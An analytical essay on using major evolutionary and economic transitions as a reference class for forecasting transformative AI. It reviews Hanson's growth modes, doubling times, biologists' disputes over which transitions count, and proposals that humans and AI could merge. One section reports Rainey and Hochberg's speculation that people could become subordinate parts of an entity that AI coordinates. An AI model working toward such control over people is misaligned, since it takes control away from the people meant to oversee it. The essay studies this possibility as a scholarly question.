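# Major evolutionary transitions as a reference class for forecasting transformative AI

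## The argument in outline

Some researchers forecast the effects of advanced AI by comparing it with the largest changes in the history of life and of the human economy, such as the origin of complex cells, the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Such changes are rare, and some of them left the world growing much faster than before. If AI belongs to the same series, the earlier cases may indicate how large its effects will be, how quickly they will arrive, and when. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

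1. History contains a few shifts that changed the rate at which life or the economy grows.
2. These shifts resemble one another in size, speed or spacing.
3. AI is the next such shift.
4. AI's effect will therefore have a similar size, speed or date.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. Growth may have sped up continuously, leaving no separate shifts to count. The shifts may be real but have nothing measurable in common. AI may turn out to be an ordinary innovation, or some other technology may bring the next shift. A pattern found in three or four cases may not extend to another. The following sections test these steps in turn.

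Forecasters call this kind of reasoning an outside view. It predicts a new case from the record of a reference class, the set of similar past cases, and sets aside the details of the new one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recounts a typical example in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was when they said they had finished similar work in the past. Yudkowsky doubts that the lesson carries over to AI, because the history of growth contains very few similar cases, while the students had many.

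Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies the same distinction to the world economy. Population growth is slowing, and output per person in the leading economies has risen steadily for two centuries. An inside view based on these trends suggests growth of 2.5% a year or less in this century. The outside view is based on the longer record, in which growth has accelerated markedly at least twice in 10,000 years. Roodman asks readers to use the outside view to challenge the inside view, without asking them to prefer it.

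In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) put the argument in numerical form by fitting a few periods of steady growth to two million years of estimated output. He concluded that if faster growth is still possible, and if the next shift resembles the earlier ones, then within a century the world economy may double in weeks. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later article for engineers in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson makes the case in plain words and cautions that it would be foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the patterns.

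A weaker conclusion requires only the premise that growth rates have changed before, but it yields no date or doubling time. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) describes an "ignorance story" in which growth has risen a great deal over history, nobody fully understands why, and so nobody should rule out another rise. Holden Karnofsky takes a similar position in *A note on historical economic growth*. He sees no very strong reason for the series to follow any particular pattern, and accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if it does.

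Unlike the other premises, the premise that AI comes next can't be drawn from the record of past shifts, so Hanson supports it with economic reasoning. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a technology that replaced human labour would affect nearly the whole economy, whereas even radical nanotechnology would mainly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, a sector that Hanson put at under 10% of the American economy. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* adds that factories can double physical capital in weeks or months while the supply of workers grows slowly. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, the whole economy might double every month or so. This reasoning is an inside view, and the overall argument depends on it even when its defenders present that argument as an outside view.

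### Three series of past shifts

Writers on this subject draw on three different series of events, and often move between them without notice.

Major evolutionary transitions are changes in which separate replicating units become parts of a larger unit, or in which life gains a new way of storing and passing on information. The standard list, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew up in the 1990s, begins with the first replicating molecules. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) follows the later part of the series through multicellular life and eusociality (the organisation of ant and termite colonies, where most members do not breed) to language and the evolution of culture. Farming and industry are not on the standard list. Both changed how much people could produce, which the biologists did not set out to record.

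Economists and economic historians work with growth modes, periods in which output grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. The usual three are foraging, which began some two million years ago in Hanson's account; farming, which began about 10,000 years ago; and industry, which began a little over 200 years ago. This list begins roughly where the list of biological transitions ends, with the human lineage.

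Mixed lists join the two, and often add events from before life existed. Hanson's article lists five eras of growth: the universe, animal brains, the hunting economy, the farming economy and the industrial economy. Hanson calls the two oldest eras very speculative, and concedes in the 1998 paper that growth in brain size is not obviously growth in economic output. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev 2018) analyses two longer lists. One, compiled by the forecaster Theodore Modis and popularised by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, runs from the emergence of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. The other, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, runs from the beginning of life to the information revolution. Korotayev fits a curve to the shrinking gaps between events on each list, and the curve reaches infinity in 2029 for the first list and 2027 for the second.

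People can switch from one list to another within a few sentences. In the published conversation *What Is Intelligence?*, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton asks Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, whether a union of human and machine intelligence would be something like a ninth stage in Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's transitions. Agüera y Arcas agrees. Asked for the criterion, he proposes how big a deal the change is on a planetary scale, and offers termites and the Industrial Revolution as examples. Planetary impact is a reasonable thing to care about, but the biologists chose their stages by a different test, and their list leaves out the Industrial Revolution.

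The choice of list limits what a forecaster can infer. The biological list supplies dates and a description of what changed, but no single quantity that grows from one entry to the next, so it cannot yield a doubling time for the economy after AI. A forecaster can use it to ask other questions, such as whether people might become parts of something larger. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) reports that the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have raised this possibility for humans and AI, and calls the idea speculative. The economic list supplies growth rates, but it covers only three modes of growth and therefore two changes between them. Mixed lists have more entries, but they combine unlike quantities, such as brain tissue and bushels of wheat, or measure only the gaps between events that somebody judged important.

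### Output and doubling times

The economic versions of the argument rest on gross world product, the total value of goods and services produced worldwide in a year. Direct estimates cover only the last century or two. For earlier periods, Hanson relies on the economic historian Brad De Long, who worked back from population estimates. This method is defensible because for most of history people lived near subsistence, and extra output mostly fed extra people. However, a growth rate for the foraging era is then essentially a guess about how many people were alive.

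Growth rates differ so much between eras that doubling times are easier to compare. A doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double at its current rate. A doubling time of *T* years means annual growth of 2^(1/*T*) − 1, which is about 4.7% for *T* = 15 and 100% for *T* = 1.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Where the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 years | 0.0003% | Foraging era, in IEEE Spectrum |
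| 900 years | 0.08% | Farming era, same article |
| 19 years | 3.7% | World output from 2000 to 2019, in Roodman |
| 15 years | 4.7% | Industrial era, in IEEE Spectrum |
| 2.6 years | 30% | Threshold of "explosive growth", in Davidson |
| 1 year | 100% | For comparison |
| 1 month | about 4,100-fold | Slow end of Hanson's forecast |

The step from foraging to farming made growth roughly 250 times as fast, and the step from farming to industry made it about 60 times as fast. Hanson's article applies the same factors to the present and concludes that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a week and a month. But dividing a doubling time of 15 years by these factors gives a range of about three weeks to three months. The published range fits better with the 6.3-year doubling time that Hanson's preferred 1998 model gives for industry once its slow transition is complete. The forecast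 is dramatic either way, since an economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, but the result depends heavily on the doubling time used as the starting point.

### Date, speed and later growth

Forecasts of this kind concern three separate quantities: when the shift comes, how quickly it happens, and how fast growth is afterwards. People who write about AI usually use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from notable to overwhelming capability or economic effect. A "fast takeoff" means only that this period is short.

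The date, speed and size of a shift in growth can vary independently. For example, a shift could begin in 2040, when the world economy is doubling every 15 years, and raise growth within a single year to a lasting rate of one doubling every five years. The change would be very quick, but the new rate, about 15% a year, would be fairly modest and below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Growth could instead climb for thirty years and settle at a doubling every month, which would be a slow change with an enormous outcome. Starting either shift in 2090 would delay it by 50 years without changing its speed or size.

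Hanson bases each of the three estimates on a different feature of the record. He estimates the date by counting doublings. The economy doubled about nine times in the foraging era, seven times in the farming era, and ten times in the industrial era by the time of the article. On that comparison the next shift is already overdue, but if the industrial era lasts for sixteen doublings, as the era of brain growth did, the shift comes around 2075. He estimates the speed of the transition from the shape of earlier ones. If the next one is as gradual, in relative terms, as the Industrial Revolution was, the economy begins to double annually within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. He estimates the growth rate after the transition from the factors of 60 and 250, and notes that this forecast does not depend on how soon machine intelligence arrives.

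The three estimates also differ in reliability. When Hanson refitted the preferred model using only data up to 1900, the estimated doubling time for the industrial mode was 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 years from the full data, but the estimated date when that mode would become dominant moved from 2020 to about 2060. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing seem less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

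Korotayev's work illustrates this independence with an opposite case. The two mixed lists give dates only a few years from the present. Korotayev interprets 2029, when the curve goes to infinity, as the point after which the pace of change begins to slow. Many readers would instead take such a curve as a forecast of boundless acceleration, and a list of dates cannot show which reading is right.

### A definition that contains the comparison

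Much of this debate concerns "transformative AI", a term whose usual definition already refers to the economic list. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains that the term describes effects on the world, whereas "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" describe what a system can do.

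Open Philanthropy meant the comparison with the Industrial Revolution seriously. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who hear the phrase think of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business literature, which usually denotes something far smaller. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. In these charts, the change after the first Industrial Revolution is much larger than any they show for the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

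The definition of transformative AI therefore partly builds in the comparison. Anyone who asks what transformative AI will do to the economy has assumed an effect at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, because AI with a smaller effect would not count. The definition does not establish that any AI will qualify, or when or how fast the change would happen. The definition is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares several definitions and finds it far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change "comparable to the industrial revolution".

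One remedy is to define transformative AI by a rate of economic growth. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the term for AI that makes gross world product grow by about 20 to 30% a year, which Davidson describes as roughly ten times the current rate. The AI evaluation organisation METR notes that other writers also use economic thresholds, including growth of 10% a year. Cotra's definition is easier to test, but it requires a much smaller acceleration than the historical pattern implies. Growth of 20 to 30% a year means a doubling every 2.6 to 3.8 years, which is only four to six times as fast as Hanson's 15-year figure, whereas the smaller of the two past jumps was sixtyfold. AI could therefore meet Cotra's definition even if the premise that such shifts are similar in size is wrong.

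## What biologists count as a major transition

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry did not compile their list to forecast anything. They wanted to explain why some lines of descent became more complex over 3.5 billion years, while bacteria, which still dominate the planet, stayed comparatively simple. Their 1995 book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, attributes the increase to eight changes:

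1. Replicating molecules came to live together in compartments.
2. Separate genes joined into chromosomes.
3. DNA and proteins took over from RNA, which had served as both gene and enzyme.
4. Simple cells without a nucleus (prokaryotes) gave rise to complex cells with one (eukaryotes).
5. Sexual populations arose from asexual ones.
6. Single-celled organisms gave rise to animals, plants and fungi.
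7. Solitary animals formed colonies with non-breeding members.
8. Primate societies became human societies with language.

Each of these changes joined separate units into a larger one, introduced a new way of passing on information, or both. These two features define a major transition. Importance is not a criterion. Herron (2021) points out in *What are the major transitions?* that the book deliberately excludes the move onto land and the origins of vision, flight and warm-bloodedness.

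### The revised list

Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, reduced the eight entries to seven. Chromosomes became a stage in the origin of cells, and sex became a stage in the origin of the eukaryotic cell. Szathmáry also added the origin of plastids, the bodies inside plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis. Each entry on the new list has something to show under both features:

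| Transition | What joined | What was new in inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Protocells | Free replicating molecules | Genes enclosed in a cell that passes them on together |
| Genetic code and prokaryotic cells | Molecular networks, each with part of the code | A symbolic code, in which gene sequences stand for the building blocks of proteins |
| Eukaryotic cells | A host cell and a bacterium | Two sets of genes working together in separate compartments |
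| Plastids | A eukaryotic cell and a photosynthetic bacterium | A further set of genes, some of which moved to the nucleus |
| Multicellularity | Cells | Epigenetic inheritance, which passes on a cell's type without changing its DNA |
| Eusocial societies | Animals of one species | Signalling and social learning |
| Societies with language | People, many of them unrelated | Language with complex syntax |

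The first row shows why joining was difficult. Early molecules copied themselves so inaccurately that selection could preserve only single genes. Several genes together could hold more information, but they competed with one another, and parasites copied themselves fastest because they benefited from other genes without contributing anything. Compartments counter this problem. When a compartment divides, chance gives each daughter a different mix of genes, and daughters with a balanced mix grow faster. Selection between compartments therefore works against parasites, even though selection within each compartment favours them. Chromosomes reduced the competition further by linking genes together, so that one gene could no longer copy itself faster than the others.

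The genetic code is a less obvious case of joining. Before it existed, an RNA molecule had to be both a good catalyst and easy to copy. Cells don't copy proteins directly, so once a code for building them existed, proteins could take on a much wider range of forms. Szathmáry suggests that early cells had different, partly overlapping codes and exchanged genes. When one cell acquired two codes, amino acids from both would have spread through its proteins, including those that carry out translation, so that neither code could work without the other.

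Language is last on the list because of how much it can transmit. In Szathmáry's account, a new inheritance system can at first transmit only a few types of thing, but it may later allow far more possible types than there will ever be individuals, as DNA does. Language also reached that stage, so culture could accumulate without any obvious limit.

### How units join

In a transition in individuality, formerly independent units come to reproduce as one whole, and natural selection acts on that whole. The biologist David Queller distinguishes fraternal transitions, which unite similar units, such as the cells of a body or the ants of a colony, from egalitarian transitions, which unite different units, such as a host cell and the bacterium living inside it.

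According to a table in Queller's *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, fraternal groups gain first from economies of scale, whereas egalitarian partners gain first from a division of labour. Kinship limits conflict in fraternal groups, where most members can give up reproduction because their relatives reproduce for them. Egalitarian partners must both go on reproducing because neither can reproduce for the other. The fungus in a lichen, for example, cannot produce the lichen's algae. Their dependence on each other limits conflict instead.

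In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) express the effect of kinship using Hamilton's rule. It predicts that selection favours a costly act of help when *rB* − *C* > 0, where *B* is the benefit to the recipient, *C* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is their genetic relatedness. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Genetically identical cells have an *r* of 1, so any benefit larger than the cost is enough.

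The record of multicellular life fits this rule well. Species whose cells can no longer live alone have evolved only where daughter cells stay together after division, which makes the whole group a clone. Separate cells that gather into a group, as slime mould cells do, have only ever formed temporary bodies.

Szathmáry also divides each transition into three phases, following the biologist Andrew Bourke. Units form a group, something keeps the group from breaking up, and the group transforms as it evolves features of its own. In animals and plants, cells first benefited from the larger size of a clump. Control over cell division then kept the clump in order, and later some lineages set aside a separate line of reproductive cells early in an individual's life.

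Some groups have completed the first two phases but have not given rise to a great variety of descendants. Szathmáry calls these limited transitions, and his examples include lichens, ant supercolonies and animal cultures. He suggests that some of them may still diversify in the billions of years to come.

### A worked case: the eukaryotic cell

The eukaryotic cell began when an archaeon took in a bacterium. Archaea are single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with energy. The two partners were unlike each other, so the transition was egalitarian. It was also a transition in individuality, because their descendants can no longer live apart.

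Szathmáry's first phase is a cycle in which early cells fused, exchanged genes and separated again, a loose form of sex. In the second phase, the bacterium came to live permanently inside the host cell. The nucleus and modern forms of cell division evolved in the third. The order is uncertain. Biologists disagree about whether the host could engulf other cells before it acquired mitochondria, and Szathmáry writes that the picture seemed more obscure in 2015 than it had twenty years earlier.

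A host cell passes its mitochondria on to its offspring, so a mitochondrion leaves the most descendants by helping its host reproduce. This shared interest reduced conflict between the two, and West and colleagues therefore count the eukaryotic cell as a completed transition.

Inheritance also changed, because the cell now had two sets of genes. Stretches of mitochondrial DNA had probably inserted themselves into the host's genes and interrupted them. The nucleus helped by separating the place where the cell transcribes its genes from the place where it builds proteins, so the cell could cut the interruptions from the RNA copies before using them to build proteins. Mitochondria also supplied more energy per gene, so many more genes could evolve.

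All animals, plants and fungi descend from this union, but a similar union can have little effect. About 60 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* engulfed a photosynthetic bacterium and kept it. This appears to be an independent repeat of the event that gave algae and plants their plastids. Szathmáry lists it as a limited transition because no great radiation followed. Ciliates, a group of single-celled eukaryotes, are another example of a limited transition. They keep one nucleus for reproduction and another for running the cell, much as an animal separates its reproductive cells from the rest of its body. This separation has not had comparable consequences in ciliates.

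### The dispute over unity

Queller's review of the 1995 book described it as two books in one, which he titled "The Acquisition of Inheritance Characteristics" and "Cooperators since Life Began". Szathmáry accepts the description and regards the combination as a strength. Okasha's philosophical survey, also titled *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, explains why the two subjects go together. Inheritance and cooperation are distinct in principle, but in practice a new whole often needs a new form of inheritance. For example, a body with specialised organs needs a way for liver cells to produce more liver cells, even though every cell carries the same DNA.

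Biologists have never agreed on a single list of major transitions. Herron compares eight lists published since 1974, including his own, and only eukaryotes, multicellularity and eusociality appear in all of them. The genetic code appears in two and language in three.

The philosophers Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell published a broader critique in 2016. They defend its main points in *Problems with major transitions*, a later reply to Herron. One is that the list encourages a belief in progress. It starts with molecules and ends with human communication, and Maynard Smith himself had called human society "the final level of complexity so far achieved". Herron answers that most transitions in individuality did not lead to humans. Ranking organisms by the number of levels nested inside them would put ant colonies, aspen groves or certain algae at the top.

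O'Malley and Powell also object that the list mixes unique events with repeatable ones. The eukaryotic cell seems to have arisen once, whereas multicellularity has arisen many times, and they argue that a general theory can explain only what recurs. Herron replies that nobody knows whether something like eukaryotes would have appeared elsewhere if the cell merger that produced them had failed. He is right, but a forecaster still has only one case to learn from.

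The deepest disagreement is about missing events. O'Malley and Powell want a theory that explains how life came to have its present large-scale organisation, which would have to include the microbes that oxygenated the atmosphere. They would also give a much larger role to metabolism, the chemistry by which organisms obtain and use energy. Herron agrees that oxygen transformed the planet, but in the blog post *Time for a revision?* he finds that no version of the framework includes oxygenation. He argues in a later paper that none should, because oxygenation did not combine independent units into a new one. If importance were enough, nervous systems, cell walls and the paired fins of fishes could also qualify, and a category broad enough to include them all would cover the whole of evolutionary biology.

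Herron's remedy is to count all and only the changes that produce a new population of evolutionary individuals. This would exclude the genetic code and language. Herron's post notes that nobody thinks words once replicated independently and then combined into paragraphs that replicate as a unit. The count would include lichens, corals and other colonial animals, whatever their later effects. O'Malley and Powell reply that this would add thousands of events, perhaps millions, most of which explain little about life as a whole. They would rather have a theory that explains a lot than one that is unified.

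West and colleagues also restrict the list to transitions in individuality, and set two conditions. The members of a group must depend on one another so completely that they can replicate only within it, and conflict among them must be negligible. Honeybees and leaf-cutter ants meet both conditions. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can still breed without helpers. Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* depend on one another but have too much conflict. Humans meet neither condition. Okasha prefers a narrow definition too, partly because the events it covers are most likely to be objectively alike.

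Even a strict definition leaves borderline cases. In *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, Wilmsen and Kost (2026) separate the ability to function as an organism from the ability to evolve as a lineage. A mule has only the first ability, and a virus has only the second. They use this distinction to sort living things into six types, and stress that many associations are somewhere between independence and full union, with no indication of whether they will ever fully unite. The number of past transitions therefore depends partly on which cases a biologist counts.

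Herron's position is stronger for the purpose of forecasting. Someone who selects past events for their enormous effects cannot then use them to show that events of that kind have enormous effects. Herron's criterion leaves open how large the effects are, and applying it suggests that most unions of this kind change rather little. The drawback is that his list no longer resembles the one that makes AI look like the next in a series of upheavals.

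### Whether human societies belong on the list

Human society is the only entry that connects the biological series to the economic one, and O'Malley and Powell report that most readers find it the least convincing. Szathmáry defends it, though he concedes that human groups are too short-lived to form new individuals the way cells form a body. He argues that people cooperate in large numbers with non-relatives, negotiate who does what, and inherit culture through language. Grandmothers resemble a non-breeding caste because they no longer reproduce but help raise their descendants. Groups with more successful customs can also spread at the expense of others or be imitated by them.

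McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, compares human societies with the cells, bodies and colonies that earlier transitions produced. McShea does not deny that human societies were a major event in the history of life. The question is whether they became individuals by the same route, and there are four grounds for doubt:

- **Overlapping groups.** Selection can act on a society only if the society is a distinct thing, with more connections inside it than across its boundary. People belong at once to families, professions, clubs and nations that cut across one another.
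- **Slow selection.** Complex adaptations come from populations whose members reproduce in large numbers, because selection can then test many variants at once. Human societies mostly persist or grow, and most probably leave no daughter societies.
- **Reversible roles.** A liver cell never turns into a nerve cell, and many ants belong to a physical caste for life. People can change occupation, and in hunter-gatherer societies individuals often seem able to do nearly everything.
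- **No lost parts.** Selection on a larger whole tends to strip parts from its members. Mitochondria lost many of their genes, and cells in animals and plants have fewer internal structures than free-living cells. Human anatomy shows no comparable loss, and a person can still survive alone in the wild.

McShea admits that much of this is impressionistic. Nobody has measured how tightly human groups hold together compared with cells or colonies, and human brains may have shrunk over the past few thousand years, which could indicate some loss of parts. The point about slow selection is the strongest because it concerns the mechanism that would have to produce all the other signs. Nejad Kourki (2025) builds a fuller argument around it in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, reasoning that if societies do not reproduce as wholes, selection has no population of societies to shape into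 individuals. The same test would apply to any proposed union of people and AI.

Some researchers on human evolution disagree. Nejad Kourki describes the work of Yohay Carmel, who judges societies by their size, their specialisation and how far their members can live apart from the whole. Carmel finds six transitions, from the first farming settlements through cities, kingdoms and empires to, tentatively, a single global network. This would add farming to the biological list. Nejad Kourki accepts that people have become more dependent on one another, but replies that this does not mean societies have offspring.

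Language could still qualify as a new way of transmitting information, since McShea and Nejad Kourki's objections concern individuality. But it would then resemble the genetic code more than the eukaryotic cell or the ant colony, leaving a forecaster with even fewer cases to compare it with.

### What the theory says about growth and timing

Biologists have found that, across transitions, successful unions tend to have members with closely aligned interests and often lead to a division of labour. These findings help to explain why cells form lasting bodies in some lineages and only temporary ones in others. They do not include a law for how fast the new units multiply, how much they produce, or how long the next transition takes to arrive, so they do not establish the resemblances in size, speed or spacing that the second premise of the forecasting argument requires.

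Szathmáry acknowledges this limit and argues that a theory can explain a great deal without predicting. If independent units begin to join, benefit from one another's functions and show some novelty in inheritance, he would say that a transition is under way. But he considers it impossible to know in advance whether the transition will be major or limited, which is what a forecaster of AI most needs to know.

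It is also unclear whether evolution tends to produce transitions. Okasha notes that multicellularity has evolved at least sixteen times, which suggests such a tendency, but the vast majority of prokaryotic lineages have never made a transition. The first organisms were also as simple as life can be, so random change alone would eventually have produced some more complex ones. The accumulation of transitions over time is therefore weak evidence that another is due.

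A new level doesn't have to displace the old ones either. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simple and complex forms of life continue to coexist after a transition. The economic argument depends on the stronger claim that a new mode of growth comes to dominate total output.

We may eventually learn more from a more mathematical theory. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* treats major transitions as phase transitions, like the freezing of water, and derives the condition that the evolving units must be robust enough to withstand fluctuations. This condition alone does not give a waiting time in years or an economic growth rate. Forecasters have to estimate those from fossil dates or records of output, and the biologists' theory gives no reason to expect the next case to match them.

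## Whether AI would be a transition in the biologists' sense

AI could qualify as a major evolutionary transition in two ways. People and AI could join into a larger unit that reproduces as a whole, or digital technology could count as a new way of storing and passing on information. Either would support the premise that AI is the next shift, at least in the biological series. Biologists who have considered the question mostly set out conditions AI would have to meet, and present systems meet only some of them.

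### A unit made of people and AI

Natural selection can act on groups only if the groups differ from one another, produce new groups and pass on their features. Newly formed groups usually can't reproduce, and selection among groups can't explain how they gain that ability, because it requires groups that already reproduce. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes that the environment can supply the missing means of reproduction, an idea known as ecological scaffolding.

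In one of Rainey's examples, single cells in a pond need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat, which eventually becomes too heavy and collapses. Cells from a surviving mat then colonise the empty reed. The mats differ from one another, leave offspring and resemble their parents, even though the cells have no adaptations for group life. Mats that last longer leave more descendants, so selection begins to favour cells that help their mat survive.

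A laboratory experiment in the same paper used two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The experimenters kept 60 mixed communities in separate wells. Every two days they discarded half of the communities and used each survivor to start two new ones. Both strains were still present after 35 rounds when the experimenters kept the communities closest to an equal mix, but the faster-growing green strain took over when they chose survivors at random. A rule imposed from outside can therefore hold two partners together even when one grows faster. The further claim that partners can evolve to stay together after the rule is gone rests on mathematical models.

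For people and AI, the rule would be a law or custom, for example one requiring everyone to carry an AI device and every child to receive a new device with a copy of the contents of a parent's. The devices cannot reproduce by themselves, but they would multiply whenever people did. Pairs of person and device would vary, have offspring and pass on their features, so selection could act on these pairs. Rainey points out that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data. A device would depend on its owner from the start, and Rainey expects selection to make the owner depend on the device as well.

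Parents also hand down hammers, and Rainey concedes that this is strikingly similar to handing down a device with AI. But AI learns from its user and responds at once, which could make user and AI dependent on each other much sooner. Selection on these pairs also requires that the inherited contents of a device affect how many children people have. Rainey argues that phones already influence health and the choice of a partner, which makes such an effect plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

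Rainey is far more doubtful that people could merge with one another into something like a beehive. One reason is the lack of offspring societies, which McShea noted. Another is that people would gain by breaking group rules that require sacrifice, so only permanent outside enforcement could hold the group together.

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, develop the comparison with the eukaryotic cell. In the Santa Fe Institute's summary of their argument, people could become subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates. The comparison is unsettling because the cell's original partners did not end up as equals. The nucleus, which came from the archaeon, controls the mitochondrion. Rainey later added that evolutionary theory does not imply that the partner that began a union will control it. People could therefore end up in the mitochondrion's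 position even though they made the AI.

### Three routes and what each requires

Most accounts of transitions begin with partners that already exist separately. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers transitions that begin inside a single lineage, when something the lineage produced becomes part of what its offspring inherit. Most such products, including tools and language, never become part of a new individual. Some become independent lineages, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, which began as the cells of one animal and now spread between animals.

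Rainey describes three ways in which AI might develop:

| Route | How AI multiplies | What offspring would inherit | Whether a new individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | It doesn't; developers retrain and update it | Human genes and culture, as now | No, unless human–AI units themselves begin to reproduce |
| Replicating AI | AI systems produce their own descendants | People and AI each inherit from their own kind | Yes, if the two become reliably coupled and their interests align |
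| Inherited AI | People pass it on to their children | An AI system derived from the parents' | Yes, and this is the clearest autogenic case |

Rainey places today's large language models in the top row because they persist "without independent reproduction". They could still act as a scaffold by changing which people thrive. In a borderline case, institutions would allow people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

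Businesses are a less obvious possibility. They vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines, training and decision-making were all stored in an AI system, its owners could copy the system into a new company and hire new staff. The new company would resemble its parent, and competition could favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably. Companies would then have the offspring that Nejad Kourki found missing in human societies. But the staff would still have children independently of the company, so they would not share its reproductive fate. Schönfeldt also considers organisations in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, and finds it unclear how people and replicating AI could come under selection of this kind.

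In a 2023 paper, Rainey called a union of people and AI likely. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the editors' introduction to the journal issue that carried it, placed the paper in a more speculative line of enquiry. The 2026 paper is more cautious, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that it makes no prediction and only clarifies how biologists could recognise such a transition.

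### Digital information as an inheritance system

The case based on information doesn't need people and AI to merge. Robin, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information*, sort the information that organisms use into five levels:

1. Encoded information is held in genes.
2. Epigenetic information alters how genes are expressed.
3. Learned information is held in nervous systems and can spread through a population.
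4. Inscribed information is held outside the body, in anything from scent trails to books and electronic files.
5. Dark information is created by computers through processes that people cannot replicate without them.

From the third level on, the limits on total content gradually disappear. People can read a book long after its author has died, and online storage makes a vast range of material available almost anywhere at once. If language counts as a major transition because it let culture accumulate, a medium that copies culture at almost no cost seems a natural candidate for the next one.

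This classification gives less support than it first appears to for counting AI as a transition. Electronic storage belongs to the same level as writing, so digital copying extends an older system. Dark information is distinct because of who or what creates it, whereas the biologists' criterion concerns how information is stored and passed on. Robin and colleagues themselves treat AI as a possible preparation for a later transition, in which living things and machines would combine.

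Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, come closer to describing a change in transmission. Their subject is memes, meaning pieces of culture such as phrases, ideas and norms that spread by copying. Until recently memes could persist only through human minds and institutions. Language models can now copy and recombine them cheaply, people absorb the results, and developers train later models on what people write. The loop is Lamarckian, in that changes acquired during use pass into the next version. Solé and colleagues describe the spread of a meme *i* with an equation from evolutionary theory:

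d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ⱼᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is how common meme *i* is among people and language models combined, *f*ᵢ is how readily it spreads, *f̄* is the average for all memes, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the rate at which meme *j* turns into meme *i*. A meme becomes more common if it spreads better than average or if other memes often turn into it, and less common as it turns into other memes. The rates depend on what people remember and what models retain. In this account, models retain memes longer than people do, so an old phrase can go on producing variants after most people have stopped using it.

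The equation treats people and machines as one population of hosts. This is a good reason to say that machines have joined the system by which culture is inherited, but a weaker reason to say that they form a new one. Solé and colleagues assign no values to the rates, so the equation cannot yet be used to estimate how much faster culture changes with machines in the system. They think human–AI coevolution would become a major transition only if AI gained real agency and evolved autonomously, and even then a stable union would not be guaranteed.

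Biologists who count only transitions in individuality, as Herron and West and colleagues do, would reject the informational case whatever its details.

### How present AI systems measure up

Whether AI systems reproduce depends on what counts as an individual. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats each running instance of an AI system as an individual and the instances carried into the next cycle as its offspring. Instances that earn revenue can pay for more instances, so a popular system multiplies. But *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that, at least initially, people will choose which systems receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow.

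Variation is easier to find. Developers already improve prompts and whole models through repeated rounds of variation and selection, as the philosopher Maarten Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. AI also has an unusually flexible form of inheritance. New versions keep improvements made to earlier ones, and a future system might borrow code from unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares such borrowing to the way bacteria acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other species.

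The remaining condition, a shared reproductive fate, is not met. People have children with or without AI, and retiring a model doesn't stop its users from having them. The dependence is mostly one-way, since AI would disappear without people. Robin and colleagues suggest that our reliance on technology in general could be an early stage of a union in which neither side can do without the other. Even that would meet only one of West and colleagues' two conditions. Conflict between the partners would also have to become negligible.

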